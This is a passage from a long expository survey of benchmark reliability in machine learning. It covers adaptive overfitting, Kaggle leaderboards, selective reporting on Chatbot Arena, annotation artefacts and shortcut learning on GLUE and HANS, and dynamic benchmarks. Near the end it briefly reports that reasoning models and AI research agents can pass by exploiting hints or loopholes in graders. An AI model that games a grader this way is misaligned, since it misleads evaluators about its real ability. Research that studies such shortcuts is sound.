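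This works because it limits how much a contestant can learn. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a margin of 0.01 allows at most about a hundred improvements, however many submissions there are. Blum and Hardt count the possible histories of feedback and apply the formula for models fixed in advance to every model those histories could produce. With a well-chosen margin, the error of the leading score is at most of the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions instead of its square root. The coin-flip attack is almost useless, since most random lists fail to beat the record and so give the attacker no useful information, and each new record makes the next one less likely. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applies the same kind of counting to AI research agents, with feedback cut to a single bit.

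It is hard to pick the right margin before a contest starts, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. It compares the new and old submissions on each test example and requires an improvement larger than the random error of the difference between them. They tried it on 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest about photo quality. Among the top ten on the private leaderboard, only sixth and eighth place swapped.

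That contest had shown little overfitting, so the trial shows that the Ladder does no harm to an honest contest, but not that such a contest needs it. The guarantee also depends on a reasonably large test set. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that lets contestants overfit the Ladder severely when the sample is small.

Blum and Hardt suggest that people may already behave as if the Ladder were in place. A researcher who checks only whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best uses about as much information as the Ladder would release.

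### What happened on Kaggle

Kaggle's contests let researchers measure adaptive overfitting directly. As in the Netflix Prize, a public part of the test set determines the scores on the running leaderboard, a private part decides the winner, and contestants don't know which examples belong to which. Kaggle splits the test set at random in most contests, so if public scores are systematically better than private ones, the gap can only come from contestants tuning to the public scores. The new ImageNet test set didn't allow as clean a comparison because its images turned out to be harder.

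For *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues collected 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 that Kaggle scored by accuracy. For each contest, they averaged the gap between public and private accuracy over all submissions. Most of these averages were within 2 percentage points of zero, with about as many below as above, as chance alone would produce.

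Five contests had larger gaps, and all five had problems with their test data. In one, on detecting surfaces with a robot, the organisers confirmed that the public and private parts of the test set were not a proper random split. Another had about 4,000 test examples, all brain recordings from only seven people. A third had a public test set of 90 examples, and the last two had private test sets of 209 and 100.

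In the most popular of the 34 contests, contestants predicted voting outcomes and made 35,247 submissions, which were scored on a public set of 249,344 examples. Public and private accuracy stayed almost equal, even among the best tenth of submissions, although contestants could have inflated a score by about 12 points by pooling those submissions in a coin-flip attack.

The researchers did find signs of overfitting when they looked more closely. In a contest on insurance purchases, the best tenth of submissions scored about a point higher on the public test set than on the private one. The researchers also calculated how often a random split would produce gaps as large as those observed. Gaps too large to be explained by chance were most common among the top submissions and least common among competitors' first submissions, as expected if competitors were slowly adapting to the public set.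 With nearly 200,000 test examples, however, even a tiny gap is statistically significant, and the overfitting, though real in some contests, was too small to matter in practice.

Other work on Kaggle data is less reassuring about individual contests. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the site's first fifteen years, plots several contests in which public and private scores diverged widely. *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark that enters AI agents in past Kaggle contests, grades them against the private leaderboard because its makers found that submissions sometimes overfit the public one. Contestants know that the private score decides the prize, so they have a reason to distrust small public gains. Academic researchers usually have no private score. Roelofs and colleagues recommend a test set of at least 10,000 examples, but they call for broader evidence before treating that as a rule.

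When hundreds of teams score within a fraction of a point of each other, the final ranking can change a great deal even if no score moves much and nobody has overfitted. In the photo quality contest, Blum and Hardt tested whether the public leader differed significantly from each of the next nine submissions. After correcting for the nine comparisons, they found a significant difference only for the submissions in eighth and ninth place.

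### Similar models use up a test set more slowly

Mathematicians have offered several explanations for why real leaderboards hold up so much better than the worst case. One that can be checked on data is that the models are similar to each other, which Mania, Miller and colleagues proposed in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). They measured how often two of 66 ImageNet models were both right or both wrong about an image. This happened 85 percent of the time, compared with the average of 62 percent expected if the models made their mistakes independently.

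Similarity matters because chance features of a test set affect similar models in the same way. A test set that happens to contain many easy pictures raises all their scores together, so testing a second model adds little to the chance that some score is badly wrong. If the models were identical, a team could test a million of them without increasing that chance.

Suppose a team tests models on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and accepts a 5 percent risk that some score is off by more than 1 point. By the formula above, it can test about 550 models. But the formula assumes the worst case, in which a model is right half the time, and more accurate models have less random variation in their scores. An exact calculation for models that are 75.6 percent accurate, the average of the 66, gives 257,397. Taking similarity into account raises the number at least fourfold, to about a million. It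 reaches 100 million under the further assumption that a fixed share of images is easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent. The 66 models don't quite fit this assumption, but Mania and colleagues think the mismatch probably makes reuse even safer.

These figures are for models fixed in advance. Mania and colleagues also ran an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10, in which earlier results guided later choices. Twenty designs picked at random from the search agreed on 97.5 percent of images, compared with about 94 percent if their mistakes had been independent. A team can safely test ten times as many models when they are this similar.

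Mania and colleagues expect the full explanation to combine model similarity with other factors, including the habit of reacting only to new records. They leave open why the models are so alike. If it is because researchers copy each other, then copying, which Donoho credits for the field's speed, also protects its test sets. That protection would weaken if someone deliberately searched for models that differ from all the earlier ones.

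### Metric learning under equal tuning

Kaggle competitors all face the same test under the same rules, whereas in academic papers, researchers who propose a new method usually also run the comparison with older ones.

In metric learning, a network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images of the same kind get similar lists. Search engines can then find matching products, and cameras can check whether two photographs show the same face. Much of the research concerns the loss, the formula that training minimises. Two classic losses date from 2006. The contrastive loss pulls together pairs of images from the same class and pushes apart pairs from different classes until they are a set distance from each other. The triplet loss takes three images at a time and requires the first to be closer, by some margin, to one from its own class than to one from another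 class.

Later papers reported huge gains over both. Many claimed a relative improvement of more than 100 percent over the contrastive loss and nearly 50 percent over the triplet loss. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, went through the experiments behind these claims and found several things wrong:

- Some papers used a better network than the methods they compared themselves with. On a standard set of bird photographs, GoogleNet finds a matching nearest neighbour 41.1 percent of the time before any metric learning, and ResNet-50 does so 48.7 percent of the time. One widely cited paper of 2017 used ResNet-50, set its results against rivals that had used GoogleNet, and claimed a large gain.
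- Most papers had no validation set. The authors checked the test accuracy at intervals during training and reported the highest value.
- The old losses had been set up badly. The low scores that papers quoted for them seem to come partly from a 2016 paper that used only a small fraction of the possible pairs and triplets, and a triplet margin of 1 when the best value is around 0.1. Later authors copied the numbers instead of running the old losses themselves.

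Musgrave and colleagues then tested every loss with the same network, image processing and tuning budget. For each loss, they ran an automatic search over 50 settings and picked the best using only the training classes. They trained with that setting ten times and averaged the results. The table gives the share of test images whose nearest neighbour is in the same class.

| Loss | Birds (%) | Cars (%) | Products (%) |
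|---|---|---|---|
| None (network trained only on ImageNet) | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive, 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet, 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| Best of twelve methods from 2016–2019 | 67.7 | 85.5 | 76.2 |

On birds, the contrastive loss beats every newer method, though its lead over the best of them is within the margin of error. On cars and products, the best newer loss leads by 3.7 and 3.1 points, a relative improvement of between 4 and 5 percent. Papers had claimed improvements of more than 100 percent. The comparison slightly favors the newer methods, because the table picks the best of twelve for each dataset. The two winning losses, CosFace and ArcFace, came from face recognition research, which metric learning papers had consistently left out of their comparisons.

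So metric learning itself works, since any of these losses is far better than none, but most of the reported progress after 2006 did not come from the losses the papers proposed. Musgrave and colleagues fixed all the problems at once, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Tuning on the test set is unlikely to be the main one, because these test sets contain thousands of images, and on Kaggle that kind of tuning added about a point. That is too little to double a score, which better networks and badly run baselines could have done.

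An equal budget can still put some losses at a disadvantage. Musgrave and colleagues trained on batches of 32 images, and one of the newer losses, FastAP, did as well as the others when they used batches of 256. Still, FastAP is not much of an advance if it needs larger batches to match a formula from 2006.

### Transformer modifications in one codebase

Researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and others soon proposed dozens of improvements. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 of them in a single codebase. They trained each one with the same settings and about the same amount of computation, and tested it on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation.

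Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mainly small, such as a different activation function (the simple formula that each unit of the network applies to its input), or made the model larger or slower. One activation function, SwiGLU, raised the average on a set of language understanding tasks from 71.7 to 76.0 without making the model larger or slower. Several of the other helpful changes had been invented in the codebase the team was using. Narang and colleagues concluded that an improvement often depends on details of the program in which it was developed.

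To check that they had built the modifications correctly, Narang and colleagues wrote to the developers of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the new version was correct. Some modifications may still have needed their own settings, which Narang and colleagues deliberately did not tune, whereas Musgrave and colleagues had tuned every method equally hard. To test this, Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Its loss on the pre-training text fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182. They argue that a useful change should work without special settings, and that if settings were the problem, a few more of the modifications should have happened to work well with the ones used.

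I find that argument persuasive for someone choosing a design off the shelf, but it's weaker as a verdict on the ideas themselves.

The wider field had independently reached a similar judgement. Narang and colleagues point out that the most widely used language models had adopted few of the published modifications. One favourable comparison was enough to get a paper accepted, but a change spread only if it kept working in other people's programs.

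Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), using newer ideas and models about five times as large. They first trained the unmodified baseline with three random seeds to measure how much its score varied by chance. Its average score on 12 tests had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Six of the 19 modifications looked better than the baseline, but after a correction for making 19 comparisons, only two still did, by 0.9 and 0.7 points. In a model with 3 billion parameters, one of those two broke down during training with all three seeds. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, so even the remaining gain is less certain than the paper's statistics suggest.

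### Twenty-seven tries on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, using a statistical method like the one that rates chess players. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64 percent of the votes between them. Nobody can memorise the test because users keep asking new questions. By 2025, companies and journalists treated the Arena as the main ranking of language models.

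In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these votes, covering 243 models. They found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and they disclose this.

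This is selective reporting, and it inflates the top score through luck. Suppose all the versions are equally good, and each score equals the true value plus normal random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that all 27 scores are less than z above the true value is Φ(z)^27, where Φ(z) is the chance for a single score. That chance is one half at z = 1.95, and on average the highest of the 27 scores is 2.0 standard deviations too high. This average error grows slowly with the number of versions, from 0.6 for two to 1.5 for ten and 2.5 for a hundred.

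Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model to Chatbot Arena twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, each with a margin of about plus or minus 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. If those are the usual 95 percent margins, the noise in a score has a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high. In that part of the table, 20 points moves a model four or five places. Yet a model with a real 20-point lead over another would win only 53 percent of the votes between them, a difference few users would notice.

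Real versions differ, so part of the gain from picking the best one is an actual improvement, at least as judged by Arena voters. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. They also simulated private testing, but they reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, so the simulation is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

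Private testing also gives a company more of the users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, shared 30 percent. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but its performance on other tasks improved little. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it differs from a lucky draw because the model did get better at what Arena users ask for.

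Singh and colleagues asked the site to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit private testing to about three versions at a time. The operators disputed the study, replying that any developer was free to submit more models and that it made no sense to publish scores for models nobody could use yet. Neither point removes the bias, because if every company picks its best score, the ranking still favours those that test the most versions. New votes after release do reduce the bias, since they played no part in the choice of version, and the inflated score should move back towards the true one as they accumulate. Earlier that month, the operators had promised to revise their rules after it emerged that Meta's high-scoring Llama 4 entry was a version tuned for conversation and not the model Meta had released.

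Hidden selection does less damage on a benchmark with fixed questions than on the Arena because, as Mania and colleagues explained, versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 versions give a developer the equivalent of 5 to 19 independent chances at a high score, depending on how similar the versions are. On the Arena, each version collects its own votes on its own questions, so the noise in the scores is closer to independent.

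Yang and Chen also checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on six tests. In 391 of the pairs, the difference was too small to show that the higher model was better, even assuming no hidden selection. In one of the other three, the evidence for the higher model, ranked third, fails if its makers privately tried three or more versions. One-place differences on such a leaderboard are therefore mostly noise, though a gap of fifty places may still mean a great deal.

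### Why Kaggle escaped

The size of the noise relative to the gaps between competitors mattered more to these rankings than the number of attempts. A Kaggle contest received 35,247 submissions without visible harm, while 27 were enough to move a model several places on the Arena. Random error was about a tenth of a point on the voting contest's public set. On the Arena it was about 10 points, in a part of the table where neighbouring models were only 3 or 4 points apart.

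Who controls the comparison also matters. Kaggle scores every entry the same way and decides the final result on data that nobody has used to choose a model. An author of a metric learning paper could choose the network, decide how carefully to tune the new loss and copy a rival's score from an old paper. A company on the Arena could decide which of its scores the public would see. These choices can skew a comparison without any dishonesty. A researcher who spends months improving a new method and an afternoon on the old one will usually find that the new one wins.

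A private test set would have fixed only part of this. If somebody had rerun the published metric learning models on new photographs of birds and cars, many of the newer models would probably have won again, because they used better networks. Someone who just wanted the best model could have trusted that ranking. But the mistake about what caused the gains mattered to researchers who later designed new losses, because they were building on ideas that had contributed almost nothing.

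Finding the cause takes many training runs. For each loss and dataset, Musgrave and colleagues' search called for 50 settings with four training runs each. Over 14 methods and three datasets, that is about 8,400 runs, before the final runs for the table. A researcher can get a publishable record for a new method with far fewer, and for years neither reviewers nor the leaderboard required more.

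## GLUE: language models that scored well for the wrong reasons

In metric learning and on the Arena, the problem was how people compared models. Even a fair comparison can mislead if models can answer a test's questions without having the ability people care about. Researchers have studied this most closely in language understanding. Models passed the human score on the field's main benchmark little more than a year after its release, but they still failed on short, simple sentences.

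### Nine tasks and one average

Before 2018, most language models that processed more than single words handled one task each. To reward a more general command of English, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) combined nine tasks into one benchmark, the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE). One task is to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and another is to tell good film reviews from bad. Three involve judging how close two sentences are in meaning, using material such as pairs of questions from Quora. The other four are forms of natural language inference. The GLUE score is the plain average over the nine tasks. To get a score, researchers upload their model's answers to a website, which checks them against correct answers that are mostly secret.

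In natural language inference, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must classify their relation as entailment, neutral or contradiction. For example, if the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" is true, then "There are animals outdoors" must be true (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true (neutral), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is false (contradiction). The largest inference task in GLUE is MultiNLI (MNLI), with 393,000 training pairs from sources that include fiction, government reports and transcribed speech.

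GLUE also has a diagnostic set of 1,100 inference examples, which doesn't count towards GLUE's average. Its makers wrote the examples by hand to cover particular features of language, such as double negation. For example, someone who has never seen a hummingbird not flying may still have seen a hummingbird. The set is scored with a kind of correlation, where 0 means uninformed guessing and 1 is perfect. Six language researchers averaged 0.80 on a sample of the examples.

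GLUE's nine main tasks had no overall human score until Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, gave paid non-experts brief instructions and 20 examples for each task. The non-experts averaged 87.1. The best model scored 83.9 as of 24 May 2019, and by early July another model had scored 88.4.

In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) credit most of this rise to pretraining. A pretrained model first learns from a huge amount of ordinary text, for example by predicting missing words. Researchers then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of the task. The strongest early model with no pretraining beyond single words scored 63.7. OpenAI's GPT reached 72.8 and Google's BERT 80.2, both in 2018. But on the diagnostic set, the best result in July 2019 was 0.42, about half the human figure.

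SuperGLUE was GLUE's harder successor. Its makers asked other researchers for tasks, received about 30 proposals, and rejected those that were too easy for BERT or too hard for untrained people. The final benchmark had eight tasks, including two from GLUE, and humans scored 89.8 on it. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that Microsoft's DeBERTa model passed the human score with 89.9 on 29 December 2020, about 20 months after the benchmark's release, and that a combination of several DeBERTa models reached 90.3 on 6 January 2021.

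The combined model beat people on only three of the eight tasks. Its largest lead, 9.1 points, was on MultiRC, a reading test in which a question can have several right answers. Without MultiRC, people would have stayed ahead by about 0.7 points on average. The human scores are also imprecise. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that SuperGLUE's creators took some of them from earlier papers and measured the rest on 100 test examples per task, with five workers voting on each. With 100 examples, a score near 90 percent has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a half-point lead in the average is weak evidence that a model had overtaken people.

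### Answering without reading the premise

Researchers made MNLI and an older dataset, SNLI, in the same way. They showed paid workers a premise and asked them to write three hypotheses: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Workers had to invent many sentences and fell into habits, such as using "not" to write a false hypothesis quickly.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises, so it couldn't do the task as intended. It still chose the right label 67 percent of the time on SNLI and about 53 percent on MNLI, compared with 34 and 35 percent for always choosing the most common label.

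It could do this because of annotation artefacts, patterns left in the data by the workers' habits. Words such as "nobody" and "never" were signs of contradiction. So was "cat", probably because many SNLI premises describe pictures of dogs. Neutral hypotheses tended to be long, since workers often added a detail or a purpose to make a sentence uncertain. Some of these habits may have come from the workers' instructions. The instructions used the sentences about two dogs in a field as their example, and "animals" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of entailment.

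Gururangan and colleagues tested how much full models relied on artefacts by splitting the test examples into those the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three leading models scored 93.4 percent on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. On MNLI it scored 87.6 and 64.1 percent. Gururangan's team concluded that researchers had overestimated progress on the task.

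The gap supports them, but a model that used only the same cues as the classifier would have scored close to zero on the hard examples. The leading model scored 72.7 percent, so it was probably using information from the premise as well.

Artefacts are difficult to remove afterwards. If researchers delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. Artefacts also appear when language models, rather than hurried workers, write the hypotheses. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes the same experiment on such hypotheses, and classifiers that were not given the premise again did well. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses also did much better on another model's than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' writing has patterns in common.

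### Three rules that usually work

A model can use the premise without working out what it means, for example by checking whether the two sentences use the same words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models had learned three such rules, and in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* they introduced a challenge set called HANS to test this. They made 30,000 sentence pairs by filling templates with common nouns and verbs. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest.

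The table shows each rule with a pair on which it fails. The last two columns give BERT's percentage accuracy on pairs where the rule works and on pairs where it fails.

| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted | Works | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: a premise entails any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95 | 16 |
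| Subsequence: it entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent: it entails any complete phrase or clause within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98 | 16 |

BERT had learned the task from MNLI, where it scored 84 percent. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would be right half the time. Scores of 4 and 16 percent are stronger evidence than a score of 50 would be, because confusion alone doesn't put a model that far below chance. BERT was answering "entailment" nearly every time, as it would if it followed the rules. It scored 0 percent when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Three older models did even worse than BERT on most of the non-entailment pairs.

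People also make mistakes on HANS. Crowd workers were right 76 percent of the time and three linguists 97 percent. But the workers did about equally well on both labels, so they probably weren't following the same rules as the models.

BERT could probably tell a subject from an object, since other tests had shown that it handles grammar well, but little in MNLI's training data required that knowledge. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could learn them as a separate exception and keep the rule. When the researchers added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100 percent. Its MNLI score rose only from 84.1 to 84.4 percent, so a researcher who looked only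 at MNLI would hardly have noticed the difference.

### A near-human score that fell to chance

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examines a result that seemed too good. BERT's best run scored 77 percent, only three points below untrained people, on a task in which a model reads a claim and a reason and picks which of two statements connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right connecting statement is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. Answering properly takes some knowledge of search engines and monopolies.

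Niven and Kao then hid the claim and the reason from BERT, and its best run still scored 71 percent using only the two connecting statements. The strongest cue they found was the word "not". It appears in just one of the two statements in 64 percent of the examples, and in those examples the statement with "not" is correct 61 percent of the time. In the test set, however, it is correct only 52 percent of the time, so "not" can't explain much of the 71 percent by itself. BERT must have been combining it with other cues, only some of which the researchers identified.

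The researchers made a second copy of every example with the claim reversed, which also reverses the right answer, so they didn't need to identify every cue. If the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, the correct connecting statement is now that all other search engines redirect to Google. With both copies in the test, every connecting statement is right once and wrong once, so no cue in the statements can help. BERT's best run fell to 53 percent, and its average was 50 percent.

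Niven and Kao say that BERT learned nothing about argument comprehension. That seems fair for this experiment, but the experiment is a poor test of what a language model can learn. The dataset was full of cues, the training set had only 1,210 examples, and 5 of BERT's 20 training runs failed altogether.

### Why an ordinary test set can't expose a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) treats all these failures, along with the texture bias of ImageNet networks, as examples of one problem, shortcut learning. Many different rules can fit the same training data. Some fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting, and a test set catches it. A shortcut works on those examples but fails when the data differ systematically, while the intended solution works in both cases.

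Their simplest demonstration is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right, so the network can tell them apart by either shape or position. It does very well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers put the shapes in other positions, it does no better than guessing, because it had learned to use position instead of shape.

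A more serious case is a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, which helped because some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others. Rats in one maze experiment similarly seemed to have remarkable colour vision until the researchers discovered that they were smelling the paint.

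A model's score rises whether a change makes it better at spotting pneumonia or better at spotting the hospital, so researchers who hill-climb on the score will keep both kinds of change.

### Old failures and newer models

By 2021 findings like these had made many researchers doubt that language models could do much. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that this doubt had gone too far. He had helped create GLUE and SuperGLUE, and had also helped expose the annotation artefacts.

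Bowman mainly complained that people cited the failures of old models as if they applied to new ones. In 2017 two researchers inserted misleading sentences into the passages of SQuAD, a reading test, and the best system's score fell from 81 to 39. Papers were still citing this as a weakness of current systems years later, although XLNet, a model from 2019, scored 69 on the same altered passages, with half the error. Bowman also looked at ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, so a reader would be comparing the newest models' successes with the failures of much older ones.

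Bowman thinks this kind of error does practical harm. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to trust researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. He proposes that anyone reporting a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current models, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model.

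HANS is a good test of his argument, because researchers soon tried it on better models. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT with RoBERTa on HANS and PAWS. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but learned from ten times as much text. PAWS is a challenge set for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Its pairs differ mainly in word order, such as "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?" and the same question with "poor" and "rich" swapped. All figures are accuracy in percent, and the HANS figures include the pairs on which the rules work.

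| Model | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM (not pretrained) | 78.1 | 49.1 | 38.9 |
| BERT, base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 36.1 |
| BERT, large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa, base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa, large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 39.5 |

From the smallest BERT to the largest RoBERTa, the MNLI score rose by 4.6 points and the HANS score by 14.6. So the models that scored higher on the leaderboard also relied less on the three rules, although nobody had chosen them for that, but they still used the rules to some extent. If the largest RoBERTa got nearly all the easy half of HANS right, as these models usually do, it got only about 55 percent right on the half where the rules fail. Scores on PAWS did not clearly improve.

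Tu and colleagues traced the gains on HANS to a small number of counterexamples in the training data. MNLI contains 727 non-entailment pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Pretraining lets a model learn from such rare cases, which it mostly can't do otherwise. When the researchers removed the non-entailment pairs with the most shared words, up to 6.4 percent of the training data, most of the pretrained models fell to near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random didn't cause this drop. Tu and colleagues think the training data contained too few counterexamples like the sentences in PAWS, which are longer and more complicated.

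They also found that the usual practice of stopping training when the validation score levels off can miss these gains. BERT's score on ordinary MNLI examples stopped rising after about three passes through the training data, but its HANS score kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping early saves computing time without lowering the leaderboard score.

*UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT, after ordinary training, is still only 9.5, 1.4 and 5.3 percent accurate on the pairs where the three rules fail. BERT dates from 2018, so these figures, though published in August 2026, don't describe AI in 2026. Somewhat newer models can have the same weakness when they learn the task from few examples. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), researchers fine-tuned LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MNLI. A training method that also gave the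 models general principles for the task improved their HANS scores, mostly on the non-entailment pairs, which shows that ordinary fine-tuning had left errors there.

More recent language models often do such tasks without fine-tuning, and many can write out their reasoning before they answer. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested several of them on sentences with nested clauses, like the one in its title. On the hardest questions about heavily nested sentences, a version of Anthropic's Claude was right 18.0 percent of the time without reasoning and 58.8 percent with it. When the sentences described something implausible, so that general knowledge was no help, the scores were 15.6 and 60.8 percent. Reasoning helped the model follow the grammar, but the model still made many mistakes. By Bowman's rule, a report of these scores should also mention that the sentences were designed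 to be difficult and that stronger models have come out since October 2025.

Fine-tuned models may still be ahead on the original benchmarks. According to *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025), language models given only instructions or a few examples are less accurate at natural language inference than models fine-tuned for it. But fine-tuning also teaches a model the habits of the people who wrote the dataset, much as EVA-02 learned to repeat ImageNet's wrong labels, so higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the fine-tuned models understand the sentences better.

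### What a challenge set can show

A challenge set tests for a shortcut that researchers already suspect. A low score on HANS can show that a model behaves as if it followed the lexical overlap rule, but a high score is weaker evidence that the model avoids shortcuts, because it may use one that nobody has thought of.

A high score becomes even weaker evidence of ability once people train for the test. After BERT had trained on the extra HANS-like pairs, its near-perfect score could have meant that it had given up the three rules or that it had memorised the templates. To find out, McCoy and colleagues tested it on another dataset, with comparisons such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog. The extra training raised BERT's accuracy from 28 to 73 percent on short sentences where word overlap is misleading, but only from 26 to 33 percent on long ones. The researchers also repeated the training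 without some of the templates. BERT handled some of the missing types well, but it scored 0 percent on passive sentences that really were entailments, probably because it had learned a new shortcut from the extra training data, where every passive was a non-entailment.

A bad score on HANS doesn't measure how often the problem would come up in practice, because McCoy and colleagues chose sentences on which the rules fail. MNLI itself has few such sentences. A failure on HANS may not matter much for sorting film reviews, but it matters more for reading a contract, where a single "unless" can change who owes what.

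Researchers can test for newer kinds of shortcut in the same way as with the balanced arguments about Google, by removing the suspected cue and checking whether the ability remains. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) studies models that write out their reasoning, and counts an answer as a shortcut if it passes when a hint or a loophole in the grader is present but fails once the researchers remove it. AI research agents can also find such loopholes.

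### Tests that change with the models

A harder benchmark gives researchers a new target, but SuperGLUE lasted less than two years. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) proposed a test that people would keep renewing. On their website, a person writes an example meant to fool the current best model and sees at once whether it worked. Other people check that the example is valid. Researchers can then train a stronger model on the collected examples, and that model becomes the target in the next round. The site opened with four tasks: inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech.

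The inference task grew out of an earlier dataset called Adversarial NLI. People wrote its examples in three rounds, trying to fool BERT in the first and groups of RoBERTa models in the next two. The RoBERTa models had also trained on the previous rounds. Models that scored above 90 percent on SNLI and MNLI got no more than 50 percent on the second and third rounds.

That comparison shows less than it seems to. Bowman points out that if a test contains only examples that a certain model got wrong, that model scores zero by construction, and similar models will do badly whatever their ability. Because people often disagree about these labels, one could even build a test this way on which a careful person scores zero. Bowman considers absolute scores on such tests meaningless as measures of ability.

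The rate at which people fool a model is more informative, because it also counts their failed attempts. In the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, crowd workers succeeded less than one time in ten. The rate still depends on who is trying, and Kiela and colleagues expected trained linguists to do much better.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt asked in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) whether such a process can keep producing better models. In their mathematical version, researchers train a model on the current data, then people find every kind of example it gets wrong and add them to the data for the next round. The final answer is a majority vote of the models from all rounds.

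Suppose first that training is perfect, so each model gets everything in its data right. The second model then avoids all of the first one's mistakes, and the third avoids those of the first two. No two models share a mistake, so a majority vote of the three is always right.

Real training leaves some share of errors, ε, so two models can make the same mistake. If the starting data resemble the cases people care about, the error of the three-way vote is still at most on the order of ε². With ε at 5 percent, that is 0.25 percent, ignoring a constant factor. This is much lower than a single model's error, but further rounds may not reduce it. Shirali and colleagues prove that on some problems the error can stay at ε²/8 or more, however many rounds people run and however they weight the examples.

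The reason is that the model can forget early batches. After 20 rounds with equal weights, each batch makes up about 5 percent of the data, so a model that is allowed a 5 percent error rate can get a whole early batch wrong and still count as well trained.

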